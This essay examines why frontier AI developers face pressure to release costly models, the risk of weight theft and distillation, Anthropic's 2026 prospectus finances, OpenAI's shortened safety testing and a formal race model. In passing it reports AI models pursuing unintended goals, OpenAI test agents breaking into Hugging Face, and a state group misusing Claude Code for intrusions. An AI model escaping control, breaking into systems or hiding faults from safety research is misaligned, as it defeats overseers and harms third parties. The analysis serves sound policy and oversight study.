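# Pressure to release a costly frontier AI model, and the risk that it is stolen or leaked

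## What a finished model is worth, and why it carries risk before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, build these models, and a new one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished model is a computer file that anyone with access to it can copy for almost nothing. The developer has commercial reasons to sell the use of the model soon, possibly before its safety staff have finished testing it. Rival companies, criminals and foreign governments have reasons to steal the file or imitate what the model can do. Because the pressure to release and the risk of theft or imitation share a cause, a measure against one can leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

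### Weights, training and inference

The file contains the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A language model converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and uses the result to predict what text comes next.

Training sets the model's weights, which start out random. The computer has the model predict a piece of text, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers call this first stage pretraining. In later stages, such as reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts the weights to favour whatever earned a reward. Inference means running the finished model. The weights stay fixed,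 and the computer does only the calculation needed for each answer.

This repetition makes training expensive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that xAI's training of its model Grok 4 took $490 million, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 246 million hours of work by Nvidia's H100 chip, or about 28,000 years on a single chip. In an older study of 45 frontier models, Epoch AI found that the cost of the final training run, including energy and wear on the hardware, had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year.

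These figures leave out most of what developers spend. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for trial experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. At two smaller Chinese companies, final runs accounted for 22.6% of this spending (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai). The estimates cover only three companies and each is very uncertain, but in all three the final runs made up a minority of the spending. Someone who takes a finished model avoids paying for the failed experiments as well as the final run.

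Copying a finished model means moving a file from one disk to another. Running it costs money, and a developer with many customers spends a lot. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, compared with $4.1 billion on training. But the inference figure covers serving all of Anthropic's customers for a year. A group that wants the model only for its own purposes needs a small part of that capacity and doesn't have to train the model.

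### Who can use a model, and who holds it

A developer can put a finished model to use in several ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a deployment decision as a choice to release a system as a standalone model, an application or a service, and notes that companies often deploy their most advanced systems internally first. The main arrangements differ in who may send the model questions and who has the model file.

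| Arrangement | Who can use the model | Who holds the weights | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and automated systems, before or without release | The developer | All use |
| Restricted release | Selected customers or testers as well | The developer | Outside access, at any time |
| General release | Any paying customer or user | The developer | Outside access, at any time |
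| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file and has the computing power | Everyone who has downloaded it | Nothing that others have already downloaded |

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a deployed model refuse or block harmful use. In a restricted or general release, every request passes through systems the developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, tighten a filter or close an account. Users of an open-weight model control the machine it runs on and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Inside the company, staff may leave safeguards off on purpose because researchers need to see what the model can do without them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists similar differences between internal and external use: staff may run the model in a different configuration, with privileged access, and for higher-stakes work.

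Weights can also reach people the developer never chose. They can be stolen, meaning taken without authority, or leaked, meaning spread by accident or by someone who had access. Security engineers use the word exfiltration for the movement of data out of the systems where it is meant to stay. A rival can also copy a model's capabilities without its weights through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training another model on them. The research institute RAND grades the protection of weights in security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the best-resourced states. One defence is an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time.

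### Why past costs drop out of the release decision

Suppose a developer has spent *T* on training a model. It expects release to bring in revenue *R* and to cost *K*, which covers computing, customer support, safety work, legal exposure and any help the release gives competitors. Releasing the model yields *R − K − T*, while locking it away unused yields *−T*. Because *T* is subtracted in both cases, release is better for the company whenever *R* is greater than *K*.

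Suppose training cost $500 million, and the developer now expects $300 million of revenue against $250 million of further costs. It would lose $450 million overall by releasing the model, compared with $500 million by shelving it. The company would never have trained the model if it had known this beforehand. But now that the model exists, the developer is better off selling access because the expected revenue exceeds the further costs by $50 million, and in principle a difference of one dollar would be enough.

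*K* includes only the costs that the developer expects to bear itself. If a customer uses the model to attack a hospital's computers and no court or regulator makes the developer pay, *K* excludes the damage. The developer can usually also delay release. A three-month delay gives time for tests, but costs the company any sales it loses while competitors catch up. Past training costs cancel out of the comparison between releasing now and releasing later too.

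The reason to release described above does not depend on what the company has already spent on the model. It would be just as strong if the company had received the weights as a gift. A manager who said "we have put half a billion into this model, so we have to ship it" would be committing the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of treating money that can't be recovered as a reason to carry on. High training costs still matter, because they indicate how much customers and investors expect such a model to earn, and because they keep most competitors out of the market.

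Past spending still adds to the pressure to release a model, because it leaves the developer with obligations. A developer that borrowed to build data centres must make repayments on fixed dates. One that raised money on a growth forecast has shareholders who expect that growth. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, describes Anthropic as under pressure to keep to its safety values while managing Wall Street's expectations. Computing contracts also commit developers to future spending. A summary by the investment firm InterCapital, which is less authoritative than the contracts themselves, lists commitments by Anthropic to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years and to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can leave the SpaceX contract at 90 days' notice, so the binding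 commitment is closer to $4 billion than to the full $45 billion.

Bills that fall due whether or not the model goes on sale matter because a company can run out of cash, although they cancel out of the comparison as *T* does. A developer with ample reserves can hold a model back for half a year and lose only the profit. One that needs new sales to meet its next payments may go out of business in that time. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, reserves do not last long without fast growth in sales.

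### The thief's side of the sum

A thief can obtain a trained model without paying *T*, but must break in, risk being caught and have enough chips to run the model. Delaney and Acharya (2025) argued in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that, with training runs approaching $1 billion and American export controls restricting the necessary hardware, a foreign adversary could find it far more attractive to steal a finished model than to build one. The owner still has its copy and may not notice the theft, but it has lost exclusive control of the model, including control over the safeguards.

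A thief who steals the weights gets one model, fixed at one date, which loses value as better models appear. The weights do not include the methods and experimental results that would help a competitor build the next model, which are a separate target for spies.

Rushing a release can also weaken the protection of the model file, because security work draws on the same company's engineers and time. According to five people familiar with the matter, cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, employees raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders, and some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company invests heavily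 in security, and in August it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to that work. The complaints come mostly from unnamed people, but the reassignment suggests that OpenAI also saw a gap in its security and needed many engineers to close it.

### METR's argument, and three ways out of it

If a model can be stolen as soon as its file exists, safety checks timed to its release come too late to prevent theft. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by the evaluation nonprofit METR, makes this case against the safety policies of the time, which focused on testing before release. Such testing suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger their customers, but a powerful model can harm others while it is still inside the company. Outsiders may steal it, employees may misuse it in secret, and the model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended.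 METR accepts that testing before release is probably necessary, but objects to treating an unreleased model as safe. It wants developers to forecast dangerous capabilities, test for them earlier, and secure the weights they have before they build anything more powerful.

According to a footnote in the essay, training is "much less reversible" than deployment. A developer that regrets a release can end the risk from malicious users by switching off public access, and can end the risk from internal use by forbidding it. But if it stops training, the weights produced so far still exist, and someone can steal them.

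The footnote leaves out deletion. A developer could physically undo training by erasing the weights, along with every backup, every intermediate version saved during training and every copy on a partner's servers. The developer would then have nothing left to steal, although copies already stolen would survive. But the company would have to pay for the training again if it ever wanted the model back, whereas storage costs next to nothing and keeps open the chance of selling or studying the model later. The same reasoning that favours releasing a model over shelving it also favours shelving it over deleting it. METR's claim is therefore easier to defend as a claim about incentives, because developers can undo training but have very little reason to.

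A company can also encrypt the model, which sacrifices less than deleting it. A thief who copies an encrypted file without its key has a useless string of digits, and the company could divide the key among several officers so that no single person could unlock it. If nobody is running the model, encryption comes close to deletion in the protection it gives, and the company can still change its mind. Encryption does much less for a model in daily use. Chips need the decrypted numbers to calculate, so the machines that run the model must have some way to decrypt it, and an attacker can target those machines or the key. Special hardware can reduce this risk. The risk remains when a company withholds a model from customers but its own staff use it all day.

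Delaying training postpones the problem, because no model file exists yet and the company has not spent the money on the run. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that in late 2026 Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, in part to improve the security around its weights. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. A delay helps against theft only if the company makes such security improvements in the meantime, and it does not protect the weights the company already has. Still, the full cost of training counts in the decision to delay, because the developer has not yet paid it.

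Parts of METR's position have since appeared in industry proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for legislation that begins with risk assessments. According to Mathur, companies would have to assess their security before training or internal deployment, without waiting for a planned release.

### Internal use as an alternative to sale

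A model that can write software and run experiments is useful to the company that built it even without customers, so the assumption above that an unreleased model earns nothing is becoming less accurate. Transformer's July 2026 article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* cites Anthropic's statement that its model Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code. When OpenAI withdrew a misbehaving model from internal use, one employee said the move came at the expense of "internal acceleration".

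A company can use a model internally and also sell it, so internal value weakens the case for release only where release takes something away from it. Delaney and Acharya pointed out in 2025 that selling an automated researcher gives competitors the same tool. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, adds that release takes staff time. Staff must build filters and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, deal with lawyers and the press, and train the model for tasks its builders do not need, such as slide design. He expects leading companies to conclude that this effort is better spent on the next model, and the gap between internal and public models to widen. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that people in both companies are already debating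 whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment.

Keeping a model for internal use only has mixed effects on the risk of theft. Rivals cannot collect its answers for distillation, and fewer data centres need a copy of the weights, but those weights become more valuable to a thief. Delaney and Acharya point out that a state which steals released models will always be some months behind, and that it must steal internal ones to reach the frontier. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Patel goes further, arguing that a model too poorly controlled for the public is certainly too poorly controlled to help build its successor. That conclusion seems hasty, since the public includes many determined strangers looking for ways around the safeguards, while a company knows who its employees are. But his argument is hard to dispute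 when the danger comes from the model's own conduct, as when OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

Outsiders also see less of a model that stays inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that legal duties apply mainly when a company releases a system externally, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment as an open question.

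Using a model internally doesn't bring in money to pay suppliers. Faster research may be worth more than sales in the long run, but SpaceX and Amazon expect payment on a schedule, and chips that serve the company's own researchers are not serving customers. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic announced two more models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in the same month as the debate that Mills describes.

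## How new models pay for themselves: Anthropic's 2026 prospectus

Private companies rarely publish what their models earn or what they owe their suppliers. Anthropic disclosed both in 2026, when it prepared for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. American law requires a company planning an IPO to give the Securities and Exchange Commission a prospectus covering its finances and the risks to its business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the best public record of how a frontier developer recovers its costs. Its cover warns that the contents are incomplete and may change. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, describes the amended version of 2 November, which added unaudited results for July to September.

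### Revenue, costs and cash

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). It was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, each more than in all of 2025. Most customers pay according to how much they use Claude, and many can cut their spending at any time. Five unnamed customers supplied about a quarter of the revenue, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), citing a confidential draft of the filing, reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

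Anthropic is close to covering its running costs. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic, as quoted by Rijo, attributes the change mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented on short contracts, at higher prices than on its long ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

The much larger net loss that made headlines, $104 billion over nine months, is a poor measure of how the business is doing. About $94 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. When Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable to their holders, and under accounting rules the company must record that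 rise as a loss even though it pays out no money.

Computing is the largest real expense, at $18.8 billion of the $34.5 billion that Anthropic spent on operations in those nine months. For the first half of the year, The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue, compared with 201% a year earlier. Subtracting that from the nine-month total leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, so the long fall in computing's share of revenue had paused. These figures cover all computing and infrastructure and don't separate out research. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, in which training cost more than inference, is still the closest guide to how the spending is divided.

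Anthropic had a lot of cash to set against these costs. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) reports that Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June, and the total was almost the same on 30 September.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay for computing

Press reports in the autumn of 2026 put Anthropic's commitments between about $417 billion and about $800 billion. The estimates varied partly because Anthropic had left its table of contractual obligations blank in October, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) points out. Reporters had to add up the contracts that the company described elsewhere in the document, or rely on the earlier draft, and they did not all count the same things.

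| Sum | What it includes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $54.6 billion | Computing contracts that Anthropic could not cancel, at the end of 2025 | Business Standard |
| At least $265.6 billion | Fixed or guaranteed minimum payments, up to June 2030 only | IBTimes UK |
| Over $417 billion | Long-term commitments by early 2026, from the confidential draft | Business Standard |
| Up to $807 billion | All the contracts listed in the October filing, including some that Anthropic can cancel | Muppidi and Hirsch |
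| About $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total in November, for purchases and leases, including deals signed after 30 September | Rijo |

The gap between $417 billion and $807 billion comes partly from new deals and partly from contracts that are not firm. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* describes the lower sum as a minimum that could nearly double with cancellable or planned contracts. InterCapital's summary put the SpaceX agreements at $1.25 billion a month, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that they have since grown to about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, and up to $120.5 billion in all. Once the 90-day notice clause takes effect in 2027, the binding part may be only about $9 billion at any one time. Anthropic has also agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036.

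The $895.4 billion leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay under arrangements with no fixed price, according to National Law Review.

For the release decision, the payment dates matter more than the total. CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months of September 2026, and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. That leaves about $378 billion for the last three and a quarter years, or $116 billion a year. Revenue at the third-quarter rate would be about $68 billion a year, so Anthropic has to keep growing to meet its contracts, even before paying salaries. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company acknowledged in the filing that it could run short of cash if it grows more slowly than it expects, because many of its computing costs are fixed while its revenue depends on usage.

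### How long a new model earns

Yeni Şafak reported in late October that more than 80% of "last quarter's" revenue came from models less than six months old, but it did not name the quarter. The phrase would normally mean July to September. However, Anthropic's October filing had no revenue figure for those months, and the last quarter with full results was April to June. The filing did include a few third-quarter statistics, so either reading is possible. The second quarter is the more cautious choice for a calculation because its revenue was lower.

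The 80% figure is also hard to interpret because it depends on how often Anthropic releases new versions as well as how much customers want them. A company that replaced every model every five months would get all its revenue from models under six months old, even if its customers had been happy with the old ones. Anthropic replaces its models often. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, names three versions of Claude Opus (4.7, 4.8 and 5) in explaining the weak third quarter, and by late October the company was selling Opus 5.5.

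It has to do this because a lead doesn't last long. None of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed in front for long, according to Yeni Şafak. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a slower decline, giving a half-life of six to twelve months for a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Both can be right, because a rival can take first place by a small margin within weeks of a launch while most of the older model's advantage over the rest of the field lasts for months.

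Open-weight models limit what a developer can charge for older capabilities. They trail closed models by only about four months, according to Epoch AI's latest estimate, as reported by Yeni Şafak. The Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the spending. On this platform at least, customers moved much of their bulk work to cheap models and kept paying Anthropic for the rest.

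Prices are falling as well. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut those of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Morningstar, an investment research firm, finds that the price of processing text with AI has dropped by 97% since the end of 2024. The effect on Anthropic's revenue has been modest so far. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, less than 4% of third-quarter revenue. Growth in usage made up for this many times over. A developer in this position can absorb falling prices as long as it has something new to sell.

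### What a delay costs

Suppose a new model will lead its market for *T* weeks (*T* earlier stood for a sum of money) and earn the same amount each week, until a rival's launch ends the lead on a date the developer can't change. If the developer releases the model *d* weeks late, it earns for *T − d* weeks instead of *T* and loses *d/T* of the revenue. If *T* is 26 weeks, or six months, a six-week delay loses 6/26 of the revenue, or 23%.

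Both assumptions affect the result. Sales usually take time to build up. If they start from zero and grow steadily until the rival arrives, the same six-week delay cuts off the last and best weeks of sales. The model then earns (20/26)², or 59%, of what it would have earned, a loss of 41%.

The fixed end date has the opposite effect. Sometimes a model stops selling because its own developer replaces it. If the replacement is also six weeks late, the model still sells for its full 26 weeks, and the company just gets its money later. The same happens if rivals are also delayed, for instance because a law or an agreement holds every company to the same tests. This is a large part of why a developer might accept an industry-wide rule but resist the same delay on its own. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will voluntarily let outside evaluators work inside the company, but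 will slow down further only if the whole industry does.

The filing allows a rough estimate of revenue from new models. Total revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion. If 80% of it came from models less than six months old, those models earned about $9.2 billion in 13 weeks, which is $0.7 billion a week or $4.3 billion in six weeks. If the 80% refers to the third quarter, they earned just over $1.0 billion a week, or $6.3 billion in six weeks.

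These sums are upper bounds on the sales lost during a delay, because most customers keep using and paying for the previous model when a new one is late. PitchBook's analysts argue that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is so deeply integrated into customers' software systems that they don't switch when a rival releases a better model. The $0.7 billion also comes from all of Anthropic's recent models, and a delay normally affects only one. If, for illustration, older models would have brought in nine-tenths of the money anyway, the loss falls to about $70 million a week, or $430 million over six weeks. Anthropic has not published the real share.

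Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter of 2026 because users disliked several Opus versions and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. Revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Weaker models seem to have slowed Anthropic's growth without driving away its existing customers.

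The estimate leaves out some costs of a delay. A new customer who chooses a rival during those six weeks may stay there for years, because the ties that keep customers with Anthropic keep them with OpenAI just as well. Anthropic would also save little on computing during the delay, since it must pay for the contracts it can't cancel whether or not it uses the machines.

### Safety measures and internal use

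Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not ...", as quoted by Yeni Şafak. This warning is about how fast its models improve, not when they go on sale, but the two are connected because a company that improves its models more slowly also spends less time in the lead. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic also said it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, with no guarantee of getting them right.

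The company also explained why a new model is worth having before anyone buys it. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026), the company wrote that "each version of Claude is used to help build the next". Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Since April, the company's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, has been worth more than its monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares. That comparison somewhat overstates the model's value, because list prices don't measure what the work was worth to Anthropic, and staff who don't pay for each request have less reason to limit their use.

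If Anthropic holds a finished model back from customers but lets its own engineers use it, it loses some sales and keeps the model's help with research. If it also restricts internal use, or puts off training the model, it loses both. A week of the precautions METR asked for, which apply before a model is released, is therefore likely to hurt a developer more than a week's hold on sales alone. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making the use of AI to speed up AI research the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

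Anthropic's use of its own models in development also makes testing harder. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A model with hidden faults could therefore weaken the work meant to find them. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a further warning that progress might run "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". In the November amendment, the company went further, saying it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of research that AI has dramatically accelerated. If models do arrive faster, each has less time to earn money before the next one replaces it, and a six-week test takes up a larger share of that time.

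### Theft by states and insiders

Among the risks to its business, Anthropic's prospectus warns that attackers could gain access to confidential information about its finances, models and other intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company named foreign states, state-sponsored groups and its own insiders as possible attackers. For example, someone could get a job at Anthropic under a false identity, or outsiders could pressure an existing employee to help them. In both cases the insider has access granted by the company, so defences against outsiders do little good.

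The filing also describes an attack that did not involve stealing the model. According to NDTV Profit's summary, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group in September 2025 that was manipulating Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 targets, and a few of the attempts succeeded. If the group had had a copy of the weights, it could have run the same operation on its own machines, where Anthropic could not have monitored it.

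A thief gains less from stealing a model when competitors catch up quickly. If open-weight models are four months behind, someone who steals the newest closed model gets roughly four months' advantage over what anyone can download. That may not justify the risk for a company that wants to sell a cheap imitation. But a state planning cyberattacks could do a great deal in four months, especially if it steals the model before release, when nobody outside the developer has had time to prepare.

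### Reasons to doubt the pressure

Anthropic can afford to delay releasing a model. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and Mowshowitz observes that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Even the higher estimate of what a six-week delay would cost, $6.3 billion, is about 5% of that reserve. The share sale in November brought in about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports another $26 billion from a private sale of shares to companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. No single payment date therefore forces Anthropic to release a model early. The pressure comes from its contracts for the years after 2027, which require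 revenue it doesn't yet have.

New shareholders cannot force a release either. The seven founders keep 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct alongside those of its investors. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and said the company would not bend to business pressure. Such a promise is easy to make on that occasion, but Anthropic had already disclosed in October that it had put off training a powerful model over security concerns. Mowshowitz is less reassured by the prospectus, in which he thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

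The warnings in the filing are weak evidence of motive. Lawyers write risk factors to protect a company from shareholders who might later claim they weren't warned, so they include whatever could plausibly go wrong. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's ran to 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX, but a long list may reflect an unusual business or careful lawyers. A company could truthfully warn that safety measures might slow it down whether it delays its models every time the tests look bad or never delays them. To find out whether a company rushed a particular release for financial reasons, one needs evidence about that release, such as how long the testers had and what they asked for.

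## Shorter safety testing at OpenAI, 2022 to 2025, and the theory of races

OpenAI now releases improved models more often than it did in 2022, and some people who test them have told reporters that they get much less time than before. Most of these complaints are anonymous, and the published testing times don't all measure the same thing.

### From seven months to one week

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, and released the model about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's launch announcement, quoted by Willison (2023), mentions six months spent "iteratively aligning" the model. OpenAI's technical paper, quoted on a reference page titled *GPT-4*, reports eight months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. These periods include more than testing, because OpenAI was also changing the model and its safeguards in response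 to what testers found.

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big trial of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported (in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal) that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into one week. Three people familiar with the matter said some safety staff felt pressured to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

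OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful, and that it would allow more time in future. A member of the preparedness team, also unnamed, said a week was enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed and had human evaluators standing by in several cities. In April it had also agreed with company leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the results were alarming.

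The fallback is the best point in OpenAI's defence, because it would have let the company act on a bad result without missing its date. It would have helped less with an ambiguous result, which takes time to interpret. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results, that the group would have little time to review them.

Other testing of GPT-4o took longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) tested successive versions from early March to late June 2024. Comparing one week with GPT-4's seven months therefore exaggerates the change. The red teamers saw versions from different stages of training, so training was probably still going on in March. If so, the gap between the end of training and release was at most about ten weeks, still far shorter than GPT-4's.

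### Days for o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a further cut. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally get several months, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a copy of a ZDNET article. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

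The testers were then working on o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. One of them, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, blamed commercial demand: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." This is direct testimony about the pressure to release, but the tester may not have seen the discussion that led to the deadline.

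Testers had also complained about which models and versions were tested. OpenAI had committed to specialised misuse tests, in which a model is fine-tuned, or trained further on chosen data, to see how much a determined person could get out of it. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Some tests also used checkpoints, versions saved before the model was finished. A former technical employee called that bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, helped by automated testing.

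Fine-tuning matters for theft as well as release, because a thief who has the weights can retrain the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published days after the Financial Times story, the company adjusts its tests to the access it expects users to have, for example by fine-tuning models whose weights it will release. It also tests a version that almost never refuses, which covers part of what a thief could do. But tests without fine-tuning don't measure how much a thief could add by teaching the model new skills.

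### What automation can replace

OpenAI argues that it needs faster tests because it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a growing set of automated evaluations that can keep up with this pace, alongside slower "deep dives" led by experts. Every model covered by the framework goes through the automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, that indicates a possibly dangerous level of ability. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a deep dive, such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

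Automated tests are a reasonable way to check for known dangers. A computer can run thousands of prepared questions through a model overnight, and a small update to a model that has already passed probably needs less work than a new model. But these tests measure only what their designers thought to ask about. According to JikGuard, GPT-4's testers found concerning capabilities only after two months. In its framework, OpenAI similarly treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users might later get a model to do.

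OpenAI released o3 later that month. According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group found that o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, fell below the framework's "High" threshold for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. This result does not show whether a longer test would have found more. Testing that would require running the short and long procedures on the same model and counting what the short one missed.

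### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically why developers might cut safety work even if all of them feared the consequences. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first true AI, which is assumed to be so powerful that only the first one matters.

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

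A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When *µ* is 1, a team gains as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

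The authors looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s − s*(1 *− e*), or *se*, so it gains *εse/µ*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε/n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

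*s = µ/(en)*

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 *− µ/(en)*.

With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double from 1/4 to 1/2. But a team that moves to complete safety while the other stays at 1/2 loses too much of its chance of winning to benefit.

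If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', it chooses *s* = *x*/*a*, again up to a maximum of 1, where *a* = *en* − *e* + 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risk. The chance of disaster is 1 − *µn*/((*n* + 1)*a*) when *µ* is less than *a*, and *aⁿ*/((*n* + 1)*µⁿ*) otherwise.

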